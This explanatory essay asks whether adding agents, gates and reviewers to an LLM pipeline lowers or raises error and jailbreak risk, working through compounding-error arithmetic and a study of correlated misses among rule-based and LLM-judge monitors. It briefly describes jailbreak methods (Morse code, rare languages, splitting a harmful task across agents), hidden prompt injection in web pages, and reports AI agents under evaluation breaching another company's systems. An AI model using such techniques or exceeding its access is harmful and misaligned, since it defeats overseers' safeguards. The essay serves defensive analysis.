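# Whether adding agents to an AI pipeline lowers or raises the risk of jailbreaks and errors

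## What an agent pipeline is, and what it means for it to fail

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, with instructions, some memory and usually a set of tools such as a web browser. The model writes its next step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as new text. This cycle repeats until the task ends. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls the surrounding software scaffolding. It also cautions that words such as "planning" refer only to an agent's outputs, which look like those of a person who plans.

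A pipeline connects several agents so that the output of one becomes input to another. Organisations have begun to link agents this way. When a company hires someone, for instance, a personnel agent may need an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up payroll. In some pipelines, ordinary software fixes the order of the steps in advance. Reid and colleagues call these workflows and keep "agent" for systems that choose their own next step, though they note that errors can cascade through both.

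People disagree about whether adding agents makes a pipeline safer. Some argue that every extra checker lowers the chance that a harmful or wrong output gets through. Others argue that every extra agent can make its own mistakes or pass on a compromised message. Each argument is right about some pipelines.

### The parts of a pipeline

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses four agents to produce a patient leaflet on a common painkiller. A planner breaks the request into questions about the maximum daily dose, interactions with other drugs, and who should avoid it. A researcher searches the web and writes notes. A writer turns the notes into a leaflet. A gate reads the leaflet and either approves it for printing or stops it.

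The planner, the researcher and the writer are worker stages, which produce or rewrite content, so they can add mistakes as well as remove them. The writer might correct a dose in the notes that looks ten times too high, but might also drop the word "not" from a warning. A gate can only pass an item or stop it, so if a leaflet gets through with a wrong dose, the error was there before the gate read it.

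Unlike a gate, a reviewer comments on another agent's work and can ask for changes. If a reviewer replaced the gate, a mistaken comment could make a correct leaflet wrong, because the writer might act on it. A gate that made the same mistake would only block a good leaflet.

The planner in this example does nothing more after handing over its list. If it also gave each question to a separate researcher and merged their notes, it would be an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. Reid and colleagues point out that the agents under an orchestrator generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor division of the work affects everything that follows.

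### Errors and attacks

Some failures are ordinary, unintended errors. For example, the researcher misreads a table and notes a daily limit of 12 grams instead of 1.2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, classes such failures as reliability problems. Its list includes fabricated facts, basic reasoning failures, misuse of tools and, where several agents work together, miscoordination.

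Other failures are caused deliberately. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues give examples in which a user writes the request in Morse code, writes it in a language that is rare in the training data, or puts a series of compliant answers to other harmful questions before it. Another method splits a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. This method is relevant to pipelines because a planner agent normally splits tasks, and a researcher agent that receives only one piece may have no reason to refuse it.

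In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent then follows them. A web page about painkillers might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI system to recommend a particular brand. Unlike a jailbreak, which the user usually attempts, an injection usually makes the user the victim, and the attacker never has to contact the pipeline. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks particularly hard to defend against because they arrive in material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

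The two kinds of failure call for different measurements. An error such as a misread table occurs at some rate regardless of the checks that follow. An attacker can look for a case that the checks miss, and an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defences. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the attacker's intended result. This rate depends a good deal on how many attempts the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, which allowed ten attempts at prompt injection against each model. Success rates fell over that period but remained relatively high, and a rate for ten attempts is a poor guide to how often a single attempt would succeed.

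### When a pipeline counts as worse than one agent

The end-to-end failure rate is the share of runs in which a wrong or harmful result leaves the pipeline. In the example, a run counts as a failure if a leaflet reaches the printer with something wrong in it, but not if the gate stops the bad draft.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is when it passes something it should stop, and a false alarm is when it stops something it should pass. False alarms matter because a gate that stopped every leaflet would reduce the end-to-end failure rate to zero but be useless. A low failure rate therefore means little unless we also know how much good work the gate stopped.

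A pipeline attenuates failure if its end-to-end failure rate is lower than that of a single agent with the same task, and amplifies failure if the rate is higher. Choosing a different baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose a single agent, with the same request and the same access to the web, produces 8 wrong leaflets in 100 runs. The planner, researcher and writer together produce 20, because each adds a few mistakes, and the gate stops half of those, so 10 reach the printer. Someone who compared the pipeline with and without its gate would report that failures had halved, even though a single agent would have produced only 8. If the three workers had produced only 12 wrong leaflets, the same gate would have let through 6, and the pipeline would have attenuated failure.

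Reid and colleagues also treat the single agent as an essential baseline because, they argue, every multi-agent system inherits the failures of single agents and adds others that arise from interaction.

### The shapes a pipeline can take

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others. The leaflet pipeline is a one-way chain, in which each agent receives messages only from the one before it.

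In another arrangement, agents work independently and an aggregator combines their answers. For example, three research agents might look up the same dose without seeing one another's notes, and a fourth agent then takes the majority answer. Reid and colleagues, whose guide is mostly about the risks of adding agents, acknowledge that this kind of voting or averaging can correct individual errors.

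In a star, an orchestrator sits at the hub and every other agent exchanges messages only with it. In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent. The "collaborative swarm" described by Reid and colleagues is close to a mesh, with agents of different specialisms discussing a problem at length and none in charge. The number of links grows quickly in a mesh, where ten agents have 45, compared with 9 in a star. Real products often mix these shapes, for example by having a star's hub send its final result through a gate.

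### The argument that more checkers make a system safer

The case for adding checkers comes from safety engineering, where it is called defence in depth. *Defense in Depth*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches to keep an enemy from breaking through the front. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military vocabulary. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators.

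A 1957 report by the US Atomic Energy Commission, which the NRC (2016) quotes, described the idea in its modern form, saying that even the destruction of a reactor core would endanger the public only if two further lines of defence also failed. In 1965 the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, used the term "defense in depth" for civilian reactors in a letter to Congress, and it remained in use.

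Most people now meet the idea as a picture of Swiss cheese. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the picture to an evening in 1987, when the psychologist James Reason was struggling with a book on human error. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason used it in 2000 in a simplified version for readers of the *British Medical Journal*, who knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power.

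*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes alarms, physical barriers, surgeons, pilots and written procedures as slices of cheese between a hazard and its victims. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident becomes possible when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason attributes the holes to slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and to what he calls latent conditions, the effects of earlier decisions by designers and managers, which may lie dormant for years.

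AI developers have adopted this reasoning. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's core principles, cites aerospace and nuclear power as models, and describes layers that would all have to fail for an incident to occur. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind invokes the same framework against misuse. They see the field moving from the search for one extremely dependable technique towards the use of several imperfect ones. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes developers adopting defence in depth across training, deployment and later monitoring.

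The 2026 edition includes its own Swiss cheese diagram. Bengio and colleagues compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone, though together they reduce infection substantially. Their example of a layered AI system combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitors. By the same argument, each new gate in a pipeline adds another layer of protection.

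Proponents of the Swiss cheese model do not claim that any layer of defense is free of holes, but they say the layers must fail on different cases. AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety site, notes that in medicine the holes line up more often than they would if the layers failed independently. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 paper, says the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. A person attempting a jailbreak, however, is deliberately searching for the holes.

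Doubts about layered safeguards have also reached policy discussions. In summer 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced an assessment of the breach by the UN-established Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In the announcement, panel member Qinghua Lu said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage risk through layered safeguards, incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but warned that those practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

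### The argument that more agents make a system more fragile

The opposing argument starts from a claim by Reid and colleagues that an agent typically accepts a strange figure and builds on it, whereas a human colleague might question it. In their invented example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a bar chart as 105 thousand. The purchasing agent then works out the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices, and a planning agent also receives the inflated forecast. Only the forecasting agent has misread anything, and the others do their jobs competently on a false premise. Reid and colleagues therefore insist that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group.

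An attacker's text can spread the same way. If the researcher in the leaflet pipeline copies a hidden instruction from a web page into its notes, the writer receives that instruction from another agent in the system, even though the writer never opened the page.

Bengio and colleagues raise this worry in the same report that recommends layering, writing that errors can "propagate and amplify" as agents interact. Their example is a literature review in which a lead agent assigns subtopics to several subagents working in parallel. Neither source shows how often agents accept a bad figure, since the manufacturer's story is a thought experiment and Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of such failures in deployed systems was still limited in early 2026.

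Reason allowed for both arguments. Larouzee and Le Coze list several hypotheses from 1988, including that a more complex system can contain more latent faults, and that a simpler system with poor defences is more vulnerable than a complex one with good defences. Complexity and defence are separate factors in these hypotheses, and a new agent may add to either.

### What "adding an agent" can mean

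An agent is not necessarily a barrier, unlike the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model. Most of the disagreement about risk arises because people use "adding agents" to mean three different changes to a pipeline.

The pharmacy chain could add a second gate after the first. The new gate might miss every bad leaflet or stop good ones, but it cannot make a leaflet wrong. If the other agents work as carefully as before, the end-to-end failure rate stays the same or falls.

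The chain could instead add a translator, which is a worker stage. The translator can introduce a wrong dose into a correct leaflet, although it may also detect one that was already there.

Or it could add a relay, an agent that reads letters from drug manufacturers and forwards them to the researcher. The relay gives outsiders a new route to the researcher, though it writes no part of the leaflet.

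What an agent does, not its job title, determines which of these it is. The researcher is a worker stage, and also a relay whenever it copies a passage from a web page into its notes. A gate becomes a reviewer if it sends its reasons back to the writer and asks for another draft, and its mistakes can then end up in the leaflet.

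## The arithmetic of adding one more stage

Whether a new stage lowers the failure rate depends on how often it repairs bad work, how often it spoils good work, and how much bad work reaches it. The two simplest cases are a worker stage that never repairs anything and a gate that never spoils anything.

### When every stage must succeed

Suppose a pipeline has n worker stages, each with the same probability p of spoiling the result, and no later stage repairs the damage. A run ends well only if all n stages succeed. If they fail independently, the chance of that is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the failure rate is

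1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 2%, a ten-stage pipeline fails in about 18% of runs, and a 35-stage pipeline fails in more than half. For the ten-stage pipeline to fail in only 2% of runs, each stage must fail no more than about 0.2% of the time.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives this formula for a chain of agents. The derivation assumes that the agents err independently and at the same rate, and that no agent makes up for an earlier one's error. If later agents sometimes make up for earlier errors, the formula gives an upper limit on the chain's error rate.

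*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecast of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model had to update a number 16 times in a row, each time multiplying it by one constant, adding another and keeping the last 16 digits. Earlier measurements had put the error rate at 4.9% per step, which implies that 44.8% of chains should be correct. In the test, 51 of 100 were correct, and chance could easily explain the difference in a sample of that size.

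Maloyan also proves the seemingly contrary result that adding a deterministic component to the end of a system never makes the system less robust. "Robust" here means that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. If the researcher in the leaflet pipeline writes identical notes for two slightly different requests, a writer that always treats the same notes the same way will produce identical leaflets. Both leaflets may contain the same new mistake, though, so the pipeline can be more robust and still wrong more often.

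### A limit that does not need independence

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the events are independent. So if n workers each fail with probability p, and any one failure spoils the result, the failure rate is at most n times p. For ten workers at 2%, the bound is 20%, close to the 18% rate for independent failures. The bound is less useful for large n, since for 60 such workers it is 120%.

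*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives an example in which three agents each write part of a software change. Each agent has a 10% error rate, so the chance of at least one error is at most 30% (the union bound), or 27.1% if errors are independent. If a central reviewer catches half the errors, the chance falls from 27.1% to 14.3%. Banu divides these last two figures by the 10% for a single agent and concludes that the team amplifies error 2.7 times without the reviewer and 1.4 times with it.

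That comparison is unfair to the team, because the single worker wrote only a third of the change. An agent that wrote all three parts, with a 10% error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time. Compared with that agent, the team loses nothing by dividing the work, and its reviewer nearly halves the failure rate. But if one agent could write the whole change with only a 10% chance of failure, the reviewer would have to catch about two thirds of the team's errors to match it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a single long model call becomes less likely to be right with every step it contains.

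### When every gate must miss

A bad item gets through a series of gates only if all of them miss it. If the misses are independent, the share of bad items that get through is the product of the miss rates. Three gates that each miss 10% of bad items together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the workers produce a bad item in 20% of runs, the end-to-end failure rate is 0.02%.

False alarms compound too, because a good item has to pass every gate. Three gates that each stop 5% of good items together stop about 14%, and ten stop about 40%.

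Many pipelines send a stopped item back for another attempt, which changes the calculation. Zhao and colleagues analyse a worker that keeps trying until every gate accepts the result. Each gate then multiplies the odds that a delivered item is bad by

miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

If the worker fails 20% of the time and the gates have the rates above, 2.6% of delivered items are bad with one gate and 0.03% with three. The average number of attempts per delivered item rises from 1.28 to 1.46.

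The same expression shows that a gate can do harm once retries are allowed. Without retries, a gate that passes 90% of bad items and only 80% of good ones would lower the end-to-end failure rate from 20% to 18% by discarding work. With retries, it would raise the rate to 22%, because it sends good drafts back more often than bad ones. The analysis also assumes that each attempt is independent. If a worker makes the same mistake every time and the gate misses it at random, unlimited retries will eventually let the mistake through.

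Checks with retries can still work very well. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of 16 maths problems, in which each problem needed the previous answer. When the model attempted a whole chain in one call, it got 65 final answers right. When it took one problem at a time and a verifier checked each answer, it solved every problem in all 70 chains. The verifier may not explain all of the improvement, since the model got 67 final answers right when it worked step by step with the full history and no verifier.

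### A stage that repairs some work and spoils some

Reviewers and most worker stages do both. Let f be the share of items that are bad when they arrive, c the share of those that the stage repairs, and e the share of good items that it spoils. The bad items that leave are the ones it failed to repair, f(1 − c), plus the ones it spoiled, (1 − f)e:

f_next = f(1 − c) + (1 − f)e

The stage repairs fc and spoils (1 − f)e, so it helps only if fc is larger than (1 − f)e. Rearranged, the condition is

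f > e / (c + e)

The earlier formulas are special cases. If c is zero, repeating the stage gives the formula for workers that must all succeed. If e is zero, it gives the product formula for gates, with 1 − c as the miss rate.

A reviewer that repairs half of the bad items and spoils 2% of the good ones breaks even when about 3.8% of items are bad (0.02 / 0.52). The table shows the failure rate after repeated reviews for one system that starts well above that point and one that starts below it.

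| Reviews | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.7% |

Both systems approach 3.8%, and each review roughly halves the remaining distance. More reviews of the same quality cannot bring the weak system below that level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same recursion for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer, with separate rates for each question.

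### Why the same reviewer can help a weak system and harm a strong one

Suppose this reviewer reads 1,000 items. If 200 are bad, it repairs 100 of them and spoils 16 of the 800 good ones. If only 10 are bad, it repairs 5 and spoils about 20. The reviewer is no worse in the second case, but it has much less bad work to repair and somewhat more good work to damage.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this accounting is exact for any set of tasks scored before and after the extra stage. If 75% of items start out good, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the spoiling rate for the stage to help. If 95% start out good, it must be more than 19 times the spoiling rate, so a stage that spoils more than about 5% of good items cannot help, even if it repairs every bad one.

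One of Reitich's examples comes from a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school maths problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. Only 9 answers were wrong at first, so the review corrected at most 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the answers that a range of open-weight models repaired and spoiled when revising. Two of the models each repaired 35% of their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B, working on school maths, started with only 17% of its answers right. Revision spoiled 19% of those, but accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes/no questions about a text, started with 89% right. Revision spoiled only 5% of those, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Revision would have raised its accuracy only if more than about 13.5% of its first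 answers had been wrong, and 10.7% were. The comparison is not controlled, because the tasks differed as well as the models, but the starting accuracy explains why the model that spoiled a smaller share of its right answers lost accuracy while the other gained.

Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the yes/no questions, but in only 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports better results, with average gains on every benchmark for a group of models that included Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Right answers turned wrong at a rate of at most 2.1% on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and up to 13.25% on two benchmarks of hard questions. The paper suggests that the SAT rate may be low because solutions are easy to verify. Gemini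 Pro, which started from stronger answers, gained less than weaker models on the hard benchmarks.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct than the shallow errors of weaker models. If so, c falls as the system improves. With c at 20% instead of 50%, the reviewer in the table would break even at a failure rate of 9%, so adding it to a system that fails 8% of the time would increase failures.

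The measured gain from adding an agent again depends on the baseline. Reitich gave two models the same 500 arithmetic problems. Mistral solved 34.6% alone and 85.2% after seeing a worked solution by Llama 3.2. That is a gain of 50.6 points over Mistral alone, but only 1.4 over Llama alone, which solved 83.8%. When Llama saw Mistral's solutions instead, its accuracy fell to 67.4%. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones.

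### What the formulas assume

Correlated failures have opposite effects on workers and gates. If two workers tend to fail on the same runs, they spoil fewer runs in total, and the chain does better than the formula predicts. Maloyan notes that for three or more agents, correlations between pairs are not enough to determine whether the chain does better or worse than predicted. If gates tend to miss the same items, they do worse than the formula predicts. Three gates that miss the same 10% of bad items let through 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% calculated above.

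Assuming a constant error rate is also a simplification. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that on most tasks models were more likely to make an error after earlier mistakes, and that reasoning models were affected too. Once a chain has gone wrong, it may therefore accumulate errors faster than the formula predicts. In the test with GPT-6 Astra, error rates varied sharply between points in the chain, although the average rate gave a good forecast for whole chains.

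The repair and spoiling rates also depend on what the stage receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it also received supporting material written by Mistral. The rates depend on the mix of tasks too. In another of Reitich's experiments, rates averaged over arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting predicted final accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. For problems from a single level, the same rates had an average error of 7.1 points.

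The formula for a chain of workers treats every error as permanent, but agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors on web tasks, typically within three steps. The mixed formula is a better model for pipelines whose workers can recover this way.

None of these formulas accounts for an attacker. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past three gates, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker should need fewer attempts to reach the same odds.

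Finally, the formulas assume that the other agents work as carefully as before. A gate that stops half of all bad items achieves nothing if the workers produce twice as many because it is there. If the gate misses only 10%, the workers' failure rate would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The classical case for redundancy comes from *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), based on five lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. He asked whether a machine could be reliable if each of its parts sometimes failed at random. He began with a memory unit that, in every cycle, has the same small chance of flipping to the wrong state or back to the right one. This is the mixed formula with c equal to e.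 The chance that the unit is in the wrong state drifts towards 50%, at which point it holds no information.

His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the part that takes the vote can fail as well. If the copies fail at rate f and the voting part at rate v, the result is wrong with probability

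v + (1 − 2v)(3f² − 2f³)

Von Neumann showed that repeated voting can hold errors at a stable level only if v is below one sixth. With v at 8%, the error rate settles at just over 10%. If v is one sixth or more, each further round brings the output closer to a coin toss.

His first construction for extending this to arbitrary networks required parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for every step in the calculation. He noted that a 160-step calculation would need more parts than there were thought to be electrons in the universe. According to *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026), later work established that circuits of noisy three-input parts can compute reliably as long as each part's error rate is below one sixth.

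Von Neumann's second method, multiplexing, carried each signal on a large bundle of lines and regularly used majority votes to correct errors among them. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each failing 0.5% of the time, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. The method also had to keep shuffling the lines to keep errors on neighbouring lines from becoming correlated. He conceded that a constant failure rate for every part was "an unrealistic assumption".

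His lectures also point out that when a machine delivers its result on a single line, the result cannot be more reliable than the last part that handles it. The same limit applies to agent pipelines. If a language model combines the answers of several workers and garbles 2% of the results, adding workers will not bring the failure rate below about 2%. Ordinary software can avoid this problem when it can tell whether two answers are the same, because it makes practically no mistakes in counting votes.

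Meyerson and colleagues used such a vote to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 moves. A separate agent call proposed each move, and the software kept requesting proposals until one was k votes ahead of any other. If each proposal is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins with probability

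pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes reduces errors to about one move in a million, which would still probably ruin a run of this length. A lead of four reduces them to about one in 100 million, so the whole run would fail about 1% of the time. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so this method needs far less redundancy than von Neumann's tripling. But if p is below one half, voting favours the wrong answer.

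In the actual run, a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, needed a lead of only three votes and completed every move without an error. Its mistakes were not fully independent, because far more moves began with two wrong proposals than independence would predict, until the researchers discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. The task suited voting unusually well, since the prompt supplied the strategy and each move had one correct answer that software could match exactly. Two correct drafts of a patient leaflet would rarely match word for word, so a pipeline that voted on them would need another model to judge whether they agreed, and that model could also make mistakes.

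## Whether stacked checks miss the same cases

Multiplying the miss rates of a series of checks gives their combined miss rate only if the checks miss cases independently. Real checks often miss some of the same cases, and how much their misses overlap depends a good deal on how the checks work.

### The joint miss rate of two gates

If two gates have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of bad items that both miss is

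p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product for independent gates. The second depends on φ (phi), the miss correlation, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. A negative φ means each gate tends to catch what the other misses.

The counts in the table come from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Two language models each judged 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose.

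| | Judge B misses | Judge B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A misses | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Judge A catches | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

φ is 0.43. This is the difference between the product of the two cells where the judges agree (29 × 471) and the product of the two where they disagree (30 × 30), divided by the square root of 59 × 501 × 59 × 501. Each judge missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 6 of the same actions, but both missed 29.

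When two gates have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation φ, the second catches a fraction (1 − p)(1 − φ) of the cases the first misses. For these judges that fraction is 51%, compared with 89.5% if their misses were uncorrelated.

The same φ raises the combined miss rate by a larger factor when each gate misses less. With φ at 0.1, two gates that each miss 10% let through 1.9% together, about twice the product of their miss rates. Two gates that each miss 1% let through 0.11% together, about eleven times the product.

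### Rules and judges on the same actions

An agent with access to tools can delete a company's database or publish a password in a single step, so some developers add gates that check each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested five such gates on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed, and 180 called for a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error counts.

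One gate was ordinary software that checked each proposed action against 174 hand-written text-pattern rules. The other four were language models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges did not see the human-written description of each action, because it often names the threat. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses |
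|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

On their own, the rules missed 75 dangerous actions, while Haiku missed 59. But the rules caught more of the actions that Opus missed. Only 7 dangerous actions got past both Opus and the rules, while 29 got past both Opus and Haiku.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent gates, each with the pair's average miss rate, that would let through the same share of bad items. The average is the geometric mean, g = √(p₁p₂), and the number of layers is

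ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Two independent gates score 2. Haiku and Opus score ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3.

Complete overlap gives a score of 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. The number of items both gates miss cannot exceed the number the better gate misses, so the lowest possible score is ln(lower miss rate) / ln(g), which rises as the miss rates move apart. Yang calls this the floor. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions, scored above 1.9 when paired with a judge. But the floor for that pair was already above 1.8, so the score provides very little evidence about independence.

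A gate could also refer an action to a human. The percentages so far count a referral as a catch. Yang also reports a strict count, in which a gate misses any dangerous action it doesn't stop itself. Under the strict count, any two judges together were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rules paired with one judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together were worth 1.65 and missed 19 dangerous actions, while the rules paired with any one judge missed 7 to 14.

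Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models. Some individual results changed a lot. Under the lenient count, Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The strict scores changed little, at 1.20 to 1.37 for two judges and 1.88 to 2.18 for the rules and a judge. The contrast is therefore less likely to be an accident of one model version.

### Judges from different companies

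In Yang's data, using judges from different companies did little to reduce shared mistakes. Under the strict count, pairs of Claude judges were equivalent to 1.22 to 1.32 layers, compared with 1.34 to 1.44 for GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude judge. This small advantage is doubtful because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the prompt or model version.

Yang therefore added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, gave it full records, and ran it on two of the three collections of actions. DeepSeek paired with another judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, with the lowest score for the pair with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek paired with the rules was worth 1.83 layers.

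DeepSeek and the rules each raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions, and 6 of those actions were the same. This overlap is useful because either gate can block an action on its own, so shared false alarms reduce the total number of harmless actions blocked. Together, the two gates flagged 28 harmless actions, compared with about 33 if their false alarms had been independent.

### A better layer that added nothing

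Yang also tried to improve the rules by adding extra patterns for cloud services. Under the strict count, this cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when the rules were used with any three of the judges, the same actions got through with or without the extra patterns. Nearly all of the newly caught actions came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

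The 50-pattern blocklist, by contrast, was by far the least accurate gate, but it still caught some actions that groups of three judges missed. Yang added each candidate gate in turn to the four possible groups of three judges and counted how many of each group's misses the new gate caught. Across the four groups, the blocklist caught 9 misses, a fourth judge caught 22 and the original rules caught 86. These totals can include the same action more than once.

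A check's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it would add to a pipeline that already has checks. Its developers may have improved it on the same cases that the existing checks already judge correctly.

### Where the contrast weakens

Rules can miss many dangerous actions even when their misses are nearly independent of the judges'. One of Yang's collections covered cloud services, databases and similar infrastructure, which the rules did not target. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in that collection, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. The lower figures overstate how well the rules work, because their developers had used one of those collections for tuning and had patched the rules after failures on the other. If two checks are fully independent and one misses 52.9% of dangerous actions, it will still let through about half of those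 the other misses.

Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses across the 560 dangerous actions, but did not establish that they are independent. To pass a test planned in advance, a pair had to show that the odds of the judge missing an action changed by less than a factor of two, in either direction, when the rules had missed it. None of the four pairs passed under the lenient count, and three had too little data to pass even if their misses had been perfectly independent. All four passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, even though their misses were clearly correlated. The difference between rules and judges is also clear only when the three collections are pooled, because the statistical intervals overlap within each one.

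The contrast was weaker on RedCode, another team's benchmark of risky code. Under the strict count, every gate missed most of its 558 Bash scripts. The rules missed 431, and the three Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges still overlapped more, scoring 0.11 to 0.19.

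The results also depend on how referrals are counted. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. It missed only 1.4% and was the most accurate judge if referrals count as catches, but it missed 9.8% and was unremarkable if they count as misses. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 each time. For example, GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Claude judges had missed, but it had blocked only 13 of them and referred the other 8. With referrals counted as catches, the four judges together let through 5 dangerous actions, which was no worse than most pairings of the rules with one judge. The right count for a given pipeline depends on whether a human actually reviews the referrals.

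### Why separately built parts fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority answer from all the versions is used. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

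Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams can tend to fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder than others. This can happen even if the teams never talked to each other or learned the same bad habits.

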